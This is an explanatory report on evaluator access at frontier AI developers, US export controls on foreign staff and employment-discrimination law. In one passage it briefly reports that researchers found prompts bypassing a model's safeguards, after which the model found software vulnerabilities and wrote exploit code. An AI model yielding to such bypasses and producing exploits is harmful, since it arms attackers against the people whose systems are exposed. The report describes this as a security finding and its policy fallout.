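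Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. The public version cannot include results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because outsiders can test released models without working inside OpenAI, so they need an embedded evaluator most for internal models.

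Conversations with staff are also restricted. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's evaluators may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that there is no standard yet for embedded assessment, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

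Under a further rule, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's explanation of this rule in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from rumour and honest misunderstandings, but it also means that if an employee describes a buried warning, Apollo can investigate the account but cannot publish it on the employee's word alone.

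These terms fall short of an employee's access, and Transluce itself rejects the comparison. Thezvi welcomes the pilots but concludes they don't fulfill Altman's promise, partly because none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Employees may be cautious even about permitted conversations. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three staff in October for mishandling sensitive information, and two of them believe their contact with evaluators was the reason. OpenAI disputes this.

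### Whether to give outsiders an employee's access

Least privilege is hard to apply to an evaluator. A researcher who wants to train a model can name the files she needs, but an evaluator is looking for problems that nobody has pointed out. If the developer decides in advance which documents are relevant, the evaluator is likely to miss whatever the developer has overlooked. Von Arx makes a similar case for interviews, in which employees can tell an evaluator what she is missing. The need to find unknown problems is the best argument for broad access, but it applies mainly to reading documents, messages and test results. Evaluators seldom need to change safeguards or copy weights, so a developer can let them read widely while withholding the permissions that would let them do the most damage.

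Adding six evaluators to a large staff makes little difference to the risk of theft. Under the earlier calculation's assumptions, adding six people to a group of 50 who work directly with the weights would raise the chance that at least one is compromised from 4.9% to 5.4%. With 1,000 employees, adding six would raise the chance from 63.2% to 63.5%. But evaluators may be more attractive targets than the average employee, because one person could know the secrets of several developers.

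Developers worry more about what evaluators remember. Someone who spends the spring at OpenAI and the autumn at Anthropic cannot forget how OpenAI trains its models, and may use an idea without recalling where it came from. Reuters reports that measures under discussion include having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. Watching evaluators would protect secrets but would also discourage staff from speaking frankly. Using separate teams, as METR does for Anthropic, interferes less with the investigation but requires more people, and few people have the necessary skills.

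The opposite danger is capture, in which evaluators come to share the developer's point of view. They eat lunch with the people whose work they judge, and some may hope to be hired. Their organisation also wants the developer to invite it back. Transluce expects to do a larger assessment at OpenAI in early 2027, but the two have not finalised the terms, so Transluce might lose that assessment if it writes a harsh report. Refusing payment does not remove this pressure. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should help with individuals who want jobs but do less about the organisation's dependence on continued access.

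Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A developer can choose a voluntary evaluator and ask it to leave, which a bank cannot do with its regulator. Banks also receive far more scrutiny. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer because keeping up with its internal documents would take most of their time. They could still examine a few questions thoroughly, provided their report makes clear how much they left unexamined.

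Officials with a legal right of entry would be harder to dismiss and would not depend on the developer for their next assignment. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that some critics of private auditors point to conflicts of interest in accounting and consider state regulation the only answer. But the state is also a customer of these companies, and it can already put great pressure on them. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, and the company had to disable both worldwide within hours. An official inside Anthropic might have helped the department find a narrower remedy, but might equally have shown it what else it could demand.

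A statute could limit that power by specifying what an agency may do with information its officials obtain inside a developer. Existing secrecy law does only part of this. The Trade Secrets Act can punish an official for passing a training method to a rival company, but it does not stop her own agency, when negotiating a contract with the developer, from using what she learned.

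## Nationality and export control law

American export law can require a developer to treat two engineers differently because one is a foreign citizen, even if they have the same job, vetting and badge. The law applies to what people learn at work, even when nothing leaves the building. Companies that make chips or aircraft have been subject to it for decades. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce applied it to two named Anthropic models, and the order covered the company's own foreign staff.

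### The deemed-export rule

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) control civilian products and know-how that also have military uses. The Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces them. Under the EAR, a company makes a "deemed export" when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, because the release counts as an export to that person's country.

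Suppose a developer in San Francisco employs an Indian engineer on a work visa and wants her to help design a chip. The developer must first check whether US export regulations control the design documents. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a product, and they list which kinds need a licence for which countries. Unlisted technology usually needs no licence, and the regulations do not cover published information. Documents on advanced chips may well be on the list, but most of what a frontier developer produces is not.

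A foreign engineer can usually work with a frontier model's weights without a US export licence, unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) instructs her employer otherwise. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have added the weights of some models to the Commerce Control List, but the Trump administration does not enforce the rule and announced in May 2025 that it was dropping it.

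Showing a foreign employee chip documents is a release if it reveals the technology, and a conversation can also be a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that, under a 2016 rule, neither briefly seeing an item nor having unused access to it is necessarily a release. Giving the employee an account that can open the folder containing the documents is not by itself an export, but the developer needs logs to show that the employee never opened it.

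A foreign person is, broadly, someone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected refugee or asylee. The engineer's visa lets her work, but she is still a foreign person. The developer would treat the release as an export to the country of her most recent citizenship or permanent residency. If she was born in India but later became a Canadian citizen, that country would be Canada.

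Whether a developer needs an export licence to share controlled technology with a foreign engineer depends on both the technology and her country. Exceptions let companies release some technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but Just Security notes that no comparable exception covers nationals of China. Each licence application covers one person and includes a CV, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. The regulations give the government 90 days to decide or refer the case to the President, but this period pauses in some circumstances, such as when officials ask the applicant for more information. The engineer must not do the controlled work while the application is pending. The developer has to consider this before she arrives, because the petition for several common work visas requires the employer to certify whether it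 will need an export licence for her.

Sending controlled technology from the United States to a London office is an ordinary export, and showing it there to a colleague from a third country may be a deemed re-export. Neither Britain nor the EU has a general equivalent of the American rule on deemed exports, although both restrict some technical assistance connected with weapons of mass destruction.

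### When a model's answer is controlled

Just Security argues that a model's answer can be controlled technology even if the model is not. A developer can classify a document before anyone opens it, but can't do the same for an answer that the model generates on demand.

The engineer might test whether an unreleased model could help someone produce a dangerous pathogen. If the model refuses her questions or repeats textbook material, she receives no controlled information. If it gives her an unpublished method that the list covers, the developer may have made an illegal export by letting her run the test. This is more likely when the model is more dangerous or the tester is more skilful.

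The developer has to decide whether it needs a licence before it has the test result. Applying in advance is hard because an application has to describe the technology, and the test is meant to find out what information the model can produce. Pre-release testing may also end before the government responds to the application.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) generally control only information "required" for a listed item, meaning the information specifically responsible for the features that put the item on the list. A model's answer can therefore be alarming without being controlled, and general chemistry or debugging advice seldom meets the test. The exemption for published information is harder to apply, because a model may combine many public papers into a method that none of them contains.

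Just Security recommends that developers log prompts and answers, because conventional logs of who opened which file would miss technology that a model generates. Such logs deter misuse and give the company a record if it has to report a violation. But they contain any export-controlled technology in the answers, so a foreign employee who reviews them may receive the same technology as the person who prompted the model.

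### The stricter rules for arms

Information about weapons may fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) instead. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls administers these rules, which cover military equipment and the "technical data" needed to make or use it. A developer cannot always tell beforehand which regime will cover a model's answer.

ITAR and the EAR assign people to countries differently. ITAR counts every country where someone has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. A researcher who gave up Chinese citizenship and became Canadian is Canadian under the EAR, but both Canadian and Chinese under ITAR.

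The difference could be decisive for her, because ITAR has a policy of denial for China. A developer can at least apply for a licence under the EAR based on an individual's record, but it should expect the State Department to refuse one under ITAR.

Section 126.18 of ITAR takes a more individual approach. Nationality alone does not bar someone from defence articles under this section, which permits certain transfers if the organisation relies on a clearance from the host government or screens employees for "substantive contacts" with particular countries. These include regular travel there, continuing contact with the country's agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. Just Security's proposed questions about foreign ties follow this model. However, the section was written for foreign companies that already have American approval to receive the data and that employ people of other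 nationalities, so a US developer cannot use it to avoid a licence for its own foreign staff.

### Technology control plans

Companies that handle controlled technology usually write a technology control plan, which sets out who may access it and under what safeguards. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. The plan keeps people who need a licence from accessing the technology until they have one, but it does not replace the licence. BIS may make the plan's safeguards a condition of licence approval.

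A chip manufacturer can begin its plan with an inventory of controlled files and machines. A frontier developer has fewer of these, so it would also have to consider which tasks are likely to make a model produce controlled information. The following table shows one way to sort staff along the lines Just Security suggests.

| Work | US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee | Foreign person from a partner country | Chinese citizen who is a foreign person |
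|---|---|---|---|
| Office work without controlled technology | No export restriction | No licence | No licence |
| Ordinary coding with an internal model | No export restriction | Usually no licence, but log prompts and answers | Usually no licence, but log prompts and answers |
| Reading listed technology, such as some chip designs | No export restriction | Licence exception or individual licence | Individual licence |
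| Tests designed to draw out weapons information | No export restriction | Possibly a licence under either regime | Exclusion, because ITAR approval is unlikely |

Any vetting for the role would apply in addition to these restrictions. The plan combines role-based and status-based tiers because nationality matters only for some tasks. Just Security expects that most employees will never need controlled information, so the restrictions would affect only a small set of roles.

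That expectation depends on keeping weapons tests separate from ordinary research. An engineer investigating why a model's safeguards failed may have to read the same dangerous answers as the evaluator who found the failure. If many teams do such work, the developer has to exclude more people or have someone remove the sensitive details before sharing the results.

### The directive of June 2026

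Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to the company's account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. In response to these prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of these findings and responded with export controls.

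At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. Its central demand, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), was that Anthropic obtain a licence before exporting either model, including by deemed export, "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to impose a licence requirement on one company without publishing a rule.

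Executives had less than 90 minutes to act, according to New York Times reporting cited in NDTV's *US Order on AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models remained available. Mondaq reports that the company later changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship data, which would allow a narrower response next time.

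Anthropic and the administration disagreed about the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the technique had revealed only minor, previously known flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. According to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had told Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic's staff heard inconsistent explanations. Managers told some that foreign companies might gain access to the models, while others heard about a serious security flaw.

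Other government agencies did not review the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order did not need their review, S&P Global reports. A single department could therefore restrict a company's foreign workforce within hours, without the scrutiny that might have revealed the effect on staff.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Lutnick, quoted in the Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), said the company had also committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on releases of future models and report malicious activity. None of these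 commitments covered foreign employees, and Commerce could issue a similar order for the next model.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick based the order partly on a regulation about military-intelligence users in specified countries, including China and Russia, but applied the licence requirement to foreign persons from all countries. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented. Lutnick also cited a law that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

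Export control law does not settle whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Someone who queries Fable 5 gets answers but never sees the weights or the source code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside its control if the user did not receive the underlying technology or source code. According to Mayer Brown, a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

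The government's best reply is that access might slowly hand over the technology through distillation, if an imitation trained on enough of a model's answers can do much of what the model does. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can work back from object code to something like the source code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is persuasive about what the regulations currently mean, but less so about what they should cover, because even an imperfect copy of a model could be valuable.

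For employees, the answer may depend on their level of access. An employee who only queries the model is in much the same position as a customer, but one who works directly with the weights probably receives technology, as Harvard Law Review accepts. A court could therefore rule that the order went too far for ordinary users but still uphold it for engineers who handle the weights.

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. One of its customers, the legal technology company Legion, which had staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. Legion argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls a week later.

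In November BIS published a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) describes the rule as closing a loophole for Chinese companies that use data centres abroad. The rule concerns computing hardware, so it does not settle whether a foreign employee who queries a model receives an export.

### What Anthropic's foreign staff could still use

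Anthropic's statement of 12 June confirms that the directive covered its "foreign national" employees. Just Security reports that the suspension prevented them from using the models. Financial Express wrote during the suspension that the company had not commented on internal access, and Anthropic's account of 30 June does not mention its own staff.

It is unclear whether American employees kept their access. Anthropic disabled the models for customers because it could not check their nationality, but US employers must record whether each new employee is a citizen, a permanent resident or another authorised worker, so the company could have kept access open for American staff only. It is also unclear whether foreign engineers lost access to the weights and the servers that held them, or only stopped querying the models.

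Anthropic described a ban on "foreign nationals", which in ordinary speech includes permanent residents, but Lutnick's letter used the legal term "foreign person", which excludes them. An employer that relied on press coverage instead of the letter could have denied access to permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.

The partial relief of 26 June was also odd. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which removed the licence requirement for giving Mythos 5 to Anthropic's foreign national employees but kept the controls on Fable 5. For four days, Anthropic could therefore let a foreign employee use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, but still needed a licence to let the same person use Fable 5, the safer version of the same underlying model. The exemption mentioned only employees, so it was unclear whether foreign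 contractors were covered.

### Proposals to bar foreign staff

Administration officials had suggested going further and barring foreign employees of American developers from frontier models altogether, according to a report by the technology news outlet The Information, cited by Just Security. Industry opposition kept the idea out of the executive order of 2 June. The Information also reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff after the Anthropic letter that the company had argued forcefully with the government for hiring the best people from anywhere. The details of the proposed ban, including whether it would have covered permanent residents, are not public.

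The proposal does not appear to have resurfaced publicly by early December 2026. By contrast, the White House promised in an August science strategy to attract and retain leading foreign talent in fields critical to national security (Graham, 2026, *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*). In the previous year's National Security Strategy, it had complained that global talent undercut American workers.

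Attention to Chinese espionage grew again in the autumn, after reports that US intelligence officials suspected a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of working for China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bills members of Congress tried to attach to the annual defence bill in response dealt with chip exports. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat security at frontier developers as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. A government that accepted this argument would probably take more interest in who works at these developers, but it could help them vet staff without excluding anyone by nationality.

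The nearest legislative model is the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee helped introduce in March 2025. It would restrict adversary-country nationals' access to the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The two senators pressed the department on the subject again in June 2026. IANS's *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny* (2026) gives their figures for Chinese nationals in fiscal year 2025, including about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 jobs. These figures indicate how many people such a law might affect, but they don't measure how many did anything wrong or worked on anything sensitive.

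A similar law for frontier developers would be narrower than the June directive, because it would not restrict British or Indian engineers. It would also be harder to justify than the GATE Act. The government owns the national laboratories and can decide whom to admit, but a frontier developer is a private employer and most of its secrets are not classified.

### People the legal line misses

US export law classifies staff by immigration status, which is a poor guide to loyalty. A developer that needs a licence to show a listed chip design to a Chinese employee no longer needs one once she becomes a permanent resident, even if her relatives, savings and contacts in China have not changed. A Canadian colleague who has lived in California since childhood but never obtained permanent residence is still a foreign person.

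The line also fits badly with one of the main arguments for restrictions. Cotton and Lee cite China's National Intelligence Law, which they say requires Chinese citizens to help the country's intelligence services when asked. Permanent residence in the United States does not end Chinese citizenship, so any such duty would apply equally to a permanent resident. The line also does not address Americans who spy for other countries, as Aldrich Ames and Ana Montes did.

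Citizens and permanent residents commit an offence if they send controlled technology abroad without a required licence. But export control law applies to them mainly after a theft, whereas it can also prevent a foreign person from getting access in the first place. A developer that wants earlier protection has to ask everyone in a sensitive role about foreign contacts, whatever their immigration status. It cannot simply extend the export restrictions to permanent residents, because discrimination law limits how far an employer may single them out.

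## Fair treatment and recruitment

Two federal laws set most of the limits on how an American developer may treat staff differently because of where they come from. One covers citizenship status (whether a person is a citizen, permanent resident, refugee or visa holder), and the other covers national origin (the country that a person or their ancestors came from). An employer that applies export law more strictly than it requires can break both.

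### What employers may not do

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 8—Aliens and Nationality § 1324b* (2020), an employer with more than three employees may not discriminate by citizenship status in hiring or dismissal. The section protects citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents. Permanent residents lose the protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, and workers on temporary visas never have it. An employer may discriminate if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. It may also prefer a U.S. citizen to an equally qualified non-citizen.

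Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by national origin. The law applies to most private employers with 15 or more employees and covers pay and other conditions of work, according to Proskauer's *EEOC Issues Updated Guidance on National Origin Discrimination*. It allows some citizenship rules. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing Co., Inc* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a woman whom a San Antonio clothing company had refused to hire because she was a Mexican citizen, partly because nearly all the workers there were of Mexican origin, so the company was not excluding people for their ancestry. But under federal guidelines reproduced by J. J. Keller (2022), a citizenship rule does break Title VII if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin.

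These laws only partly cover decisions about access to a model. Suppose a developer hires a permanent resident from China and then refuses to let her work with model weights because she is not a citizen. Section 1324b may not help her unless she loses the job as a result. Title VII may help if the developer gives permanent residents from Canada the access it refused her. She might also rely on section 1981, a civil rights law from 1866, which some federal courts apply to discrimination against non-citizens at any stage of an employment contract.

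| Worker | Protection by citizenship status under section 1324b | Protection by national origin under Title VII | Export licence for controlled technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recent permanent resident | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Permanent resident who missed the deadline to apply for citizenship | No | Yes | Not needed |
| Refugee or person with asylum | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
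| Worker on a temporary visa | No | Yes | Depends on the technology and country |

Title VII lets an employer turn away someone who does not meet a national security requirement, but only if the requirement comes from a security programme under a federal statute or executive order (Code of Federal Regulations, *Scope of title VII protection*, 2014). This exception covers jobs that need a security clearance, but a company's own vetting scheme, such as the SenL grades, would not qualify by itself.

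A developer can face legal risk even if it asks everyone the same questions. If it asked all applicants about relatives abroad and rejected those who had many, it would reject immigrants at a much higher rate than other applicants. Title VII can forbid such a rule even if the employer did not intend to discriminate, unless the rule is related to the job and necessary for it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, stopped pursuing most claims of this kind in 2025, but workers can still sue. The developer would have a better defence if it asked only people in sensitive roles and considered particular ties instead of counting relatives.

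In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 directly protects nationality as part of race. The Act has an exception for proportionate steps to safeguard national security. A London office that barred a Chinese engineer because of an American export order would probably have to show that the ban fell within this exception.

### Exporters that excluded too many people

General Motors made permanent residents show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work, according to the Justice Department. The company was trying to comply with export controls, but those controls treat permanent residents like citizens, so it did not need the passport. Until May 2021 it also combined its export check with the check that every US employer must make on a new employee's permission to work. Workers may choose which documents to show for the work-permission check, but General Motors demanded particular ones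 from non-citizens. It paid $365,000 in 2023.

In 2017, the law firm Clifford Chance needed 36 people to review documents for a client. It mistakenly believed that ITAR, the arms export rules, limited the work to people who held only US citizenship, so it excluded non-citizens and dual citizens. The Justice Department found that the firm had wrongly dismissed or removed three people. The firm paid a $132,000 penalty and agreed to offer them lost wages. It also had to explain the law to any client that asked for citizenship restrictions, which suggests that a developer's request would not excuse a staffing agency that excluded non-citizens.

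A company that considers only penalties has reason to exclude too many people rather than too few. Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, paid $37,008 after limiting 12 mechanic jobs to US citizens, according to the Justice Department, whereas a wilful export violation can bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

The largest such case never produced a ruling. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX for refusing to hire refugees and people with asylum, including for jobs as cooks and dishwashers. SpaceX denied wrongdoing and said export laws strictly limited whom it could employ, according to Fox Business' *DOJ seeks to drop immigration case against Musk’s SpaceX*. SpaceX won an injunction by arguing that the system of administrative judges hearing the case was probably unconstitutional. The department dropped the complaint in early 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ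 Suit Over Alleged SpaceX Immigrant Hiring Bias Dropped* (2025).

A developer can avoid these mistakes by hiring first and checking export status separately. The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) advises employers to check export status only for jobs that involve controlled items, to tell workers why they are asking, and to store the documents apart from Form I-9, which records permission to work. It adds that employers should generally use the form only for that purpose. This advice is hard to follow under an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, which covered models that staff throughout the company might use. To respond within hours, a developer would need to have already collected export records for most of its workforce.

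Developers can also face discrimination claims for favouring foreign staff. In August 2026 OpenAI and its subsidiary Statsig agreed to pay $3.2 million to settle such a claim, according to the Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers*. An employer must normally advertise a job and show that it can't find a qualified US worker before it can sponsor a visa holder for permanent residence. The department found that OpenAI kept such jobs off its careers website, demanded paper applications and advertised on the radio late at night. The settlement involved fewer than ten jobs, so it cost more than $350,000 per job. OpenAI denied wrongdoing, as Thubron reports in *OpenAI to pay $3.2 million over allegations it favored visa holders*.

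Sponsoring an employee for permanent residence matters for access because permanent residents do not need an export licence, although the settlement itself does not concern export controls. The settlement was the thirteenth since the department relaunched a programme to protect US workers in 2025. The head of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has likewise promised to fight "anti-American bias", according to Epstein Becker Green's *The EEOC, DOJ, and DOL Amplify National Origin Discrimination*. Hiring from abroad has also become more expensive. Engadget's *DOJ extracts $3.2 million from OpenAI over hiring discrimination allegations* notes that some applications for H-1B visas, which many skilled foreign workers hold, have carried a $100,000 fee since September 2025.

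### How many researchers come from abroad

Frontier developers do not publish the nationalities of their staff, so the available figures describe AI researchers more broadly. *Voices of Innovation*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, counts leading researchers in the United States. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, samples papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traces what became of some of the people in MacroPolo's first sample.

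| Count | People counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, July 2023 | Leading AI researchers in the United States | 70% foreign-born or foreign-educated |
| MacroPolo, 2019 conference | Sampled authors at US institutions | 27% took their first degree in China, 31% in the United States |
| MacroPolo, 2022 conference | Sampled authors at US institutions | 38% took their first degree in China, 37% in the United States |
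| Sheehan and Zhuang, December 2025 | 100 authors from the 2019 sample with Chinese first degrees and US posts | 87 still at US institutions |

The 70% figure is weak evidence about a developer's current staff, because about 74% of the people CSET counted held university posts when they published, and most were late in their careers or retired. MacroPolo's samples are younger and closer to current research, but MacroPolo treats the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin, so it counts someone who left China at 15 and took a first degree at Stanford as American.

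The 2022 sample covered 186 papers with 867 authors. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points for the whole sample and a somewhat larger one for subgroups. VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI* presents the gap between 38% and 37% as a Chinese lead, but a gap that small is not meaningful. China's share of authors worldwide grew from 29% in 2019 to 47% in 2022, which is far more than sampling error would explain.

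Just Security gives newer figures, in which 38% of authors at the 2024 conference were Chinese-educated. The same figures appear on *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, a website labelled version 3.0. They are doubtful because they show a rise from 29% to 38%, although MacroPolo had already found 47% for 2022. The 38% also matches MacroPolo's 2022 figure for researchers at US institutions, so somebody may have confused the two.

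### What suspicion does to recruitment

The best-studied example of official suspicion is the China Initiative, which the Justice Department began in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors also charged academics with hiding Chinese jobs or funding, and several of those cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022. The department ended the initiative the next month. Matthew Olsen, the department's head of national security, said he had found no bias in the prosecutions but accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

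In 2021 the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation, surveyed nearly 2,000 scientists at US universities. Among those who identified as Chinese, 42% felt racially profiled by the government, compared with about 9% of the others. Sheehan and Zhuang also cite the 42% figure.

Between December 2021 and March 2022, *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in permanent or tenure-track posts. It found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to respond, and many of those who had thought about leaving may never do so.

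Xie and colleagues therefore also tracked departures, using the institutional addresses on scientists' papers. According to a Stanford summary of the research, departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by 75% after the initiative began, and about two-thirds of those who left went to China. It is unclear how much of this rise the initiative caused. Departures had been growing before 2018, Chinese universities were offering better jobs, and the pandemic disrupted travel and visas.

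*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) is better suited to finding causes because it compares changes in the careers of ethnically Chinese students with those of other students over the same period. Between 2016 and 2019, the Chinese students became 16% less likely to enter a US doctoral programme, and those who did became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. More of them went to other English-speaking countries. Most of this period came before the initiative, so the study measures the effect of worsening relations between the US and China, including stricter visas, more than the effect of prosecutions.

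These results are consistent with evidence that most AI researchers have stayed. Of 100 researchers, 13 left in six years, or a little over 2% a year, and only ten of those went to China. Even so, a few departures can matter a great deal, as one of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. Sheehan and Zhuang are more concerned about attracting new researchers, because a growing share of talented Chinese researchers seem to stay in China from the start. Better opportunities at home may explain much of that.

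A frontier developer would struggle to notice this kind of loss, because people who decide not to apply leave no record. There is no public count of foreign staff who left Anthropic after the June 2026 directive, or of candidates who turned down American developers because of it. The university studies are the closest evidence available, but they may overstate the effect on developers, which pay far more than universities and do not depend on federal grants.

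### The case for closer scrutiny of foreign staff

Some officials and campaigners think developers screen foreign staff too little. Their concern extends to loyal employees, because a foreign state can threaten an employee's relatives. China has used this method against people in the United States. In 2017 its agents flew an elderly man to New Jersey to press his son, a former Chinese official, to return to China. A US jury convicted three men over the campaign in 2023. The son was a fugitive from the Chinese authorities, not an engineer, so the case shows that China is willing to put pressure on people through their relatives, but not how often it does this to technology workers.

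Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, considers it a security risk for AI companies to employ foreign nationals, according to Mint. She points out that a spy who never touches a model could still learn what a company is working on and who its partners are. Mint links her warning to the October 2026 arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. He is a Saudi citizen but also a permanent resident, so restrictions on "foreign persons" would not have applied to him.

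By June 2024, Google and OpenAI were screening staff and applicants more closely, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*, which relays a Financial Times report. H.R. McMaster, a former US national security adviser, called the threat from Chinese intelligence "absolutely real". He also advises companies on espionage, so he has both knowledge of the problem and a stake in it. The Financial Times reported worries that tighter screening would encourage xenophobia in an industry with many workers of Asian descent.

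People disagree about whether to exclude employees with foreign ties largely because nobody has measured how much those ties raise the risk. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 300 of a developer's 1,000 employees have close family in a country that might threaten them. If 1% of these employees and 0.1% of the others were compromised, excluding all 300 would remove about four-fifths of the expected number of compromised people, but it would also exclude 297 honest ones. If family ties only doubled the risk, from 0.1% to 0.2%, the same exclusion would remove less than half of the expected number.

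Questions about family and contacts are a better guide to risk than nationality, but only if people answer honestly. An employee who expects to lose her access if she reports a threat from a foreign state has good reason to hide it, and the state can then also threaten to reveal that she hid it. A developer could promise to protect the pay and position of anyone who reports such a threat, even if it has to move them to other work for a time.

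### When a developer refuses access

Failing to explain a refusal can do as much damage as the refusal itself. William Greene, an engineer and senior manager at an American defence contractor, lost his clearance in 1953 over alleged communist associations. Officials relied on informants he could not question. His employer no longer had work for him, and the only job he could find paid about a quarter of his old salary. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled that nobody had authorised the government to take away his livelihood through such a procedure. President Eisenhower then gave contractors' employees the right to a hearing.

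Staff who fail a developer's private vetting have no equivalent right. The company could tell them whether it refused access because the job does not require it or because of something in their background, since colleagues may otherwise assume it was their background. It could also let someone outside the employee's team hear an appeal. Both steps would take time, and a few explanations might help a spy, but an explanation and an appeal would catch some mistakes. In Europe, data protection law already gives employees a right, with exceptions, to see the personal data their employer holds about them.

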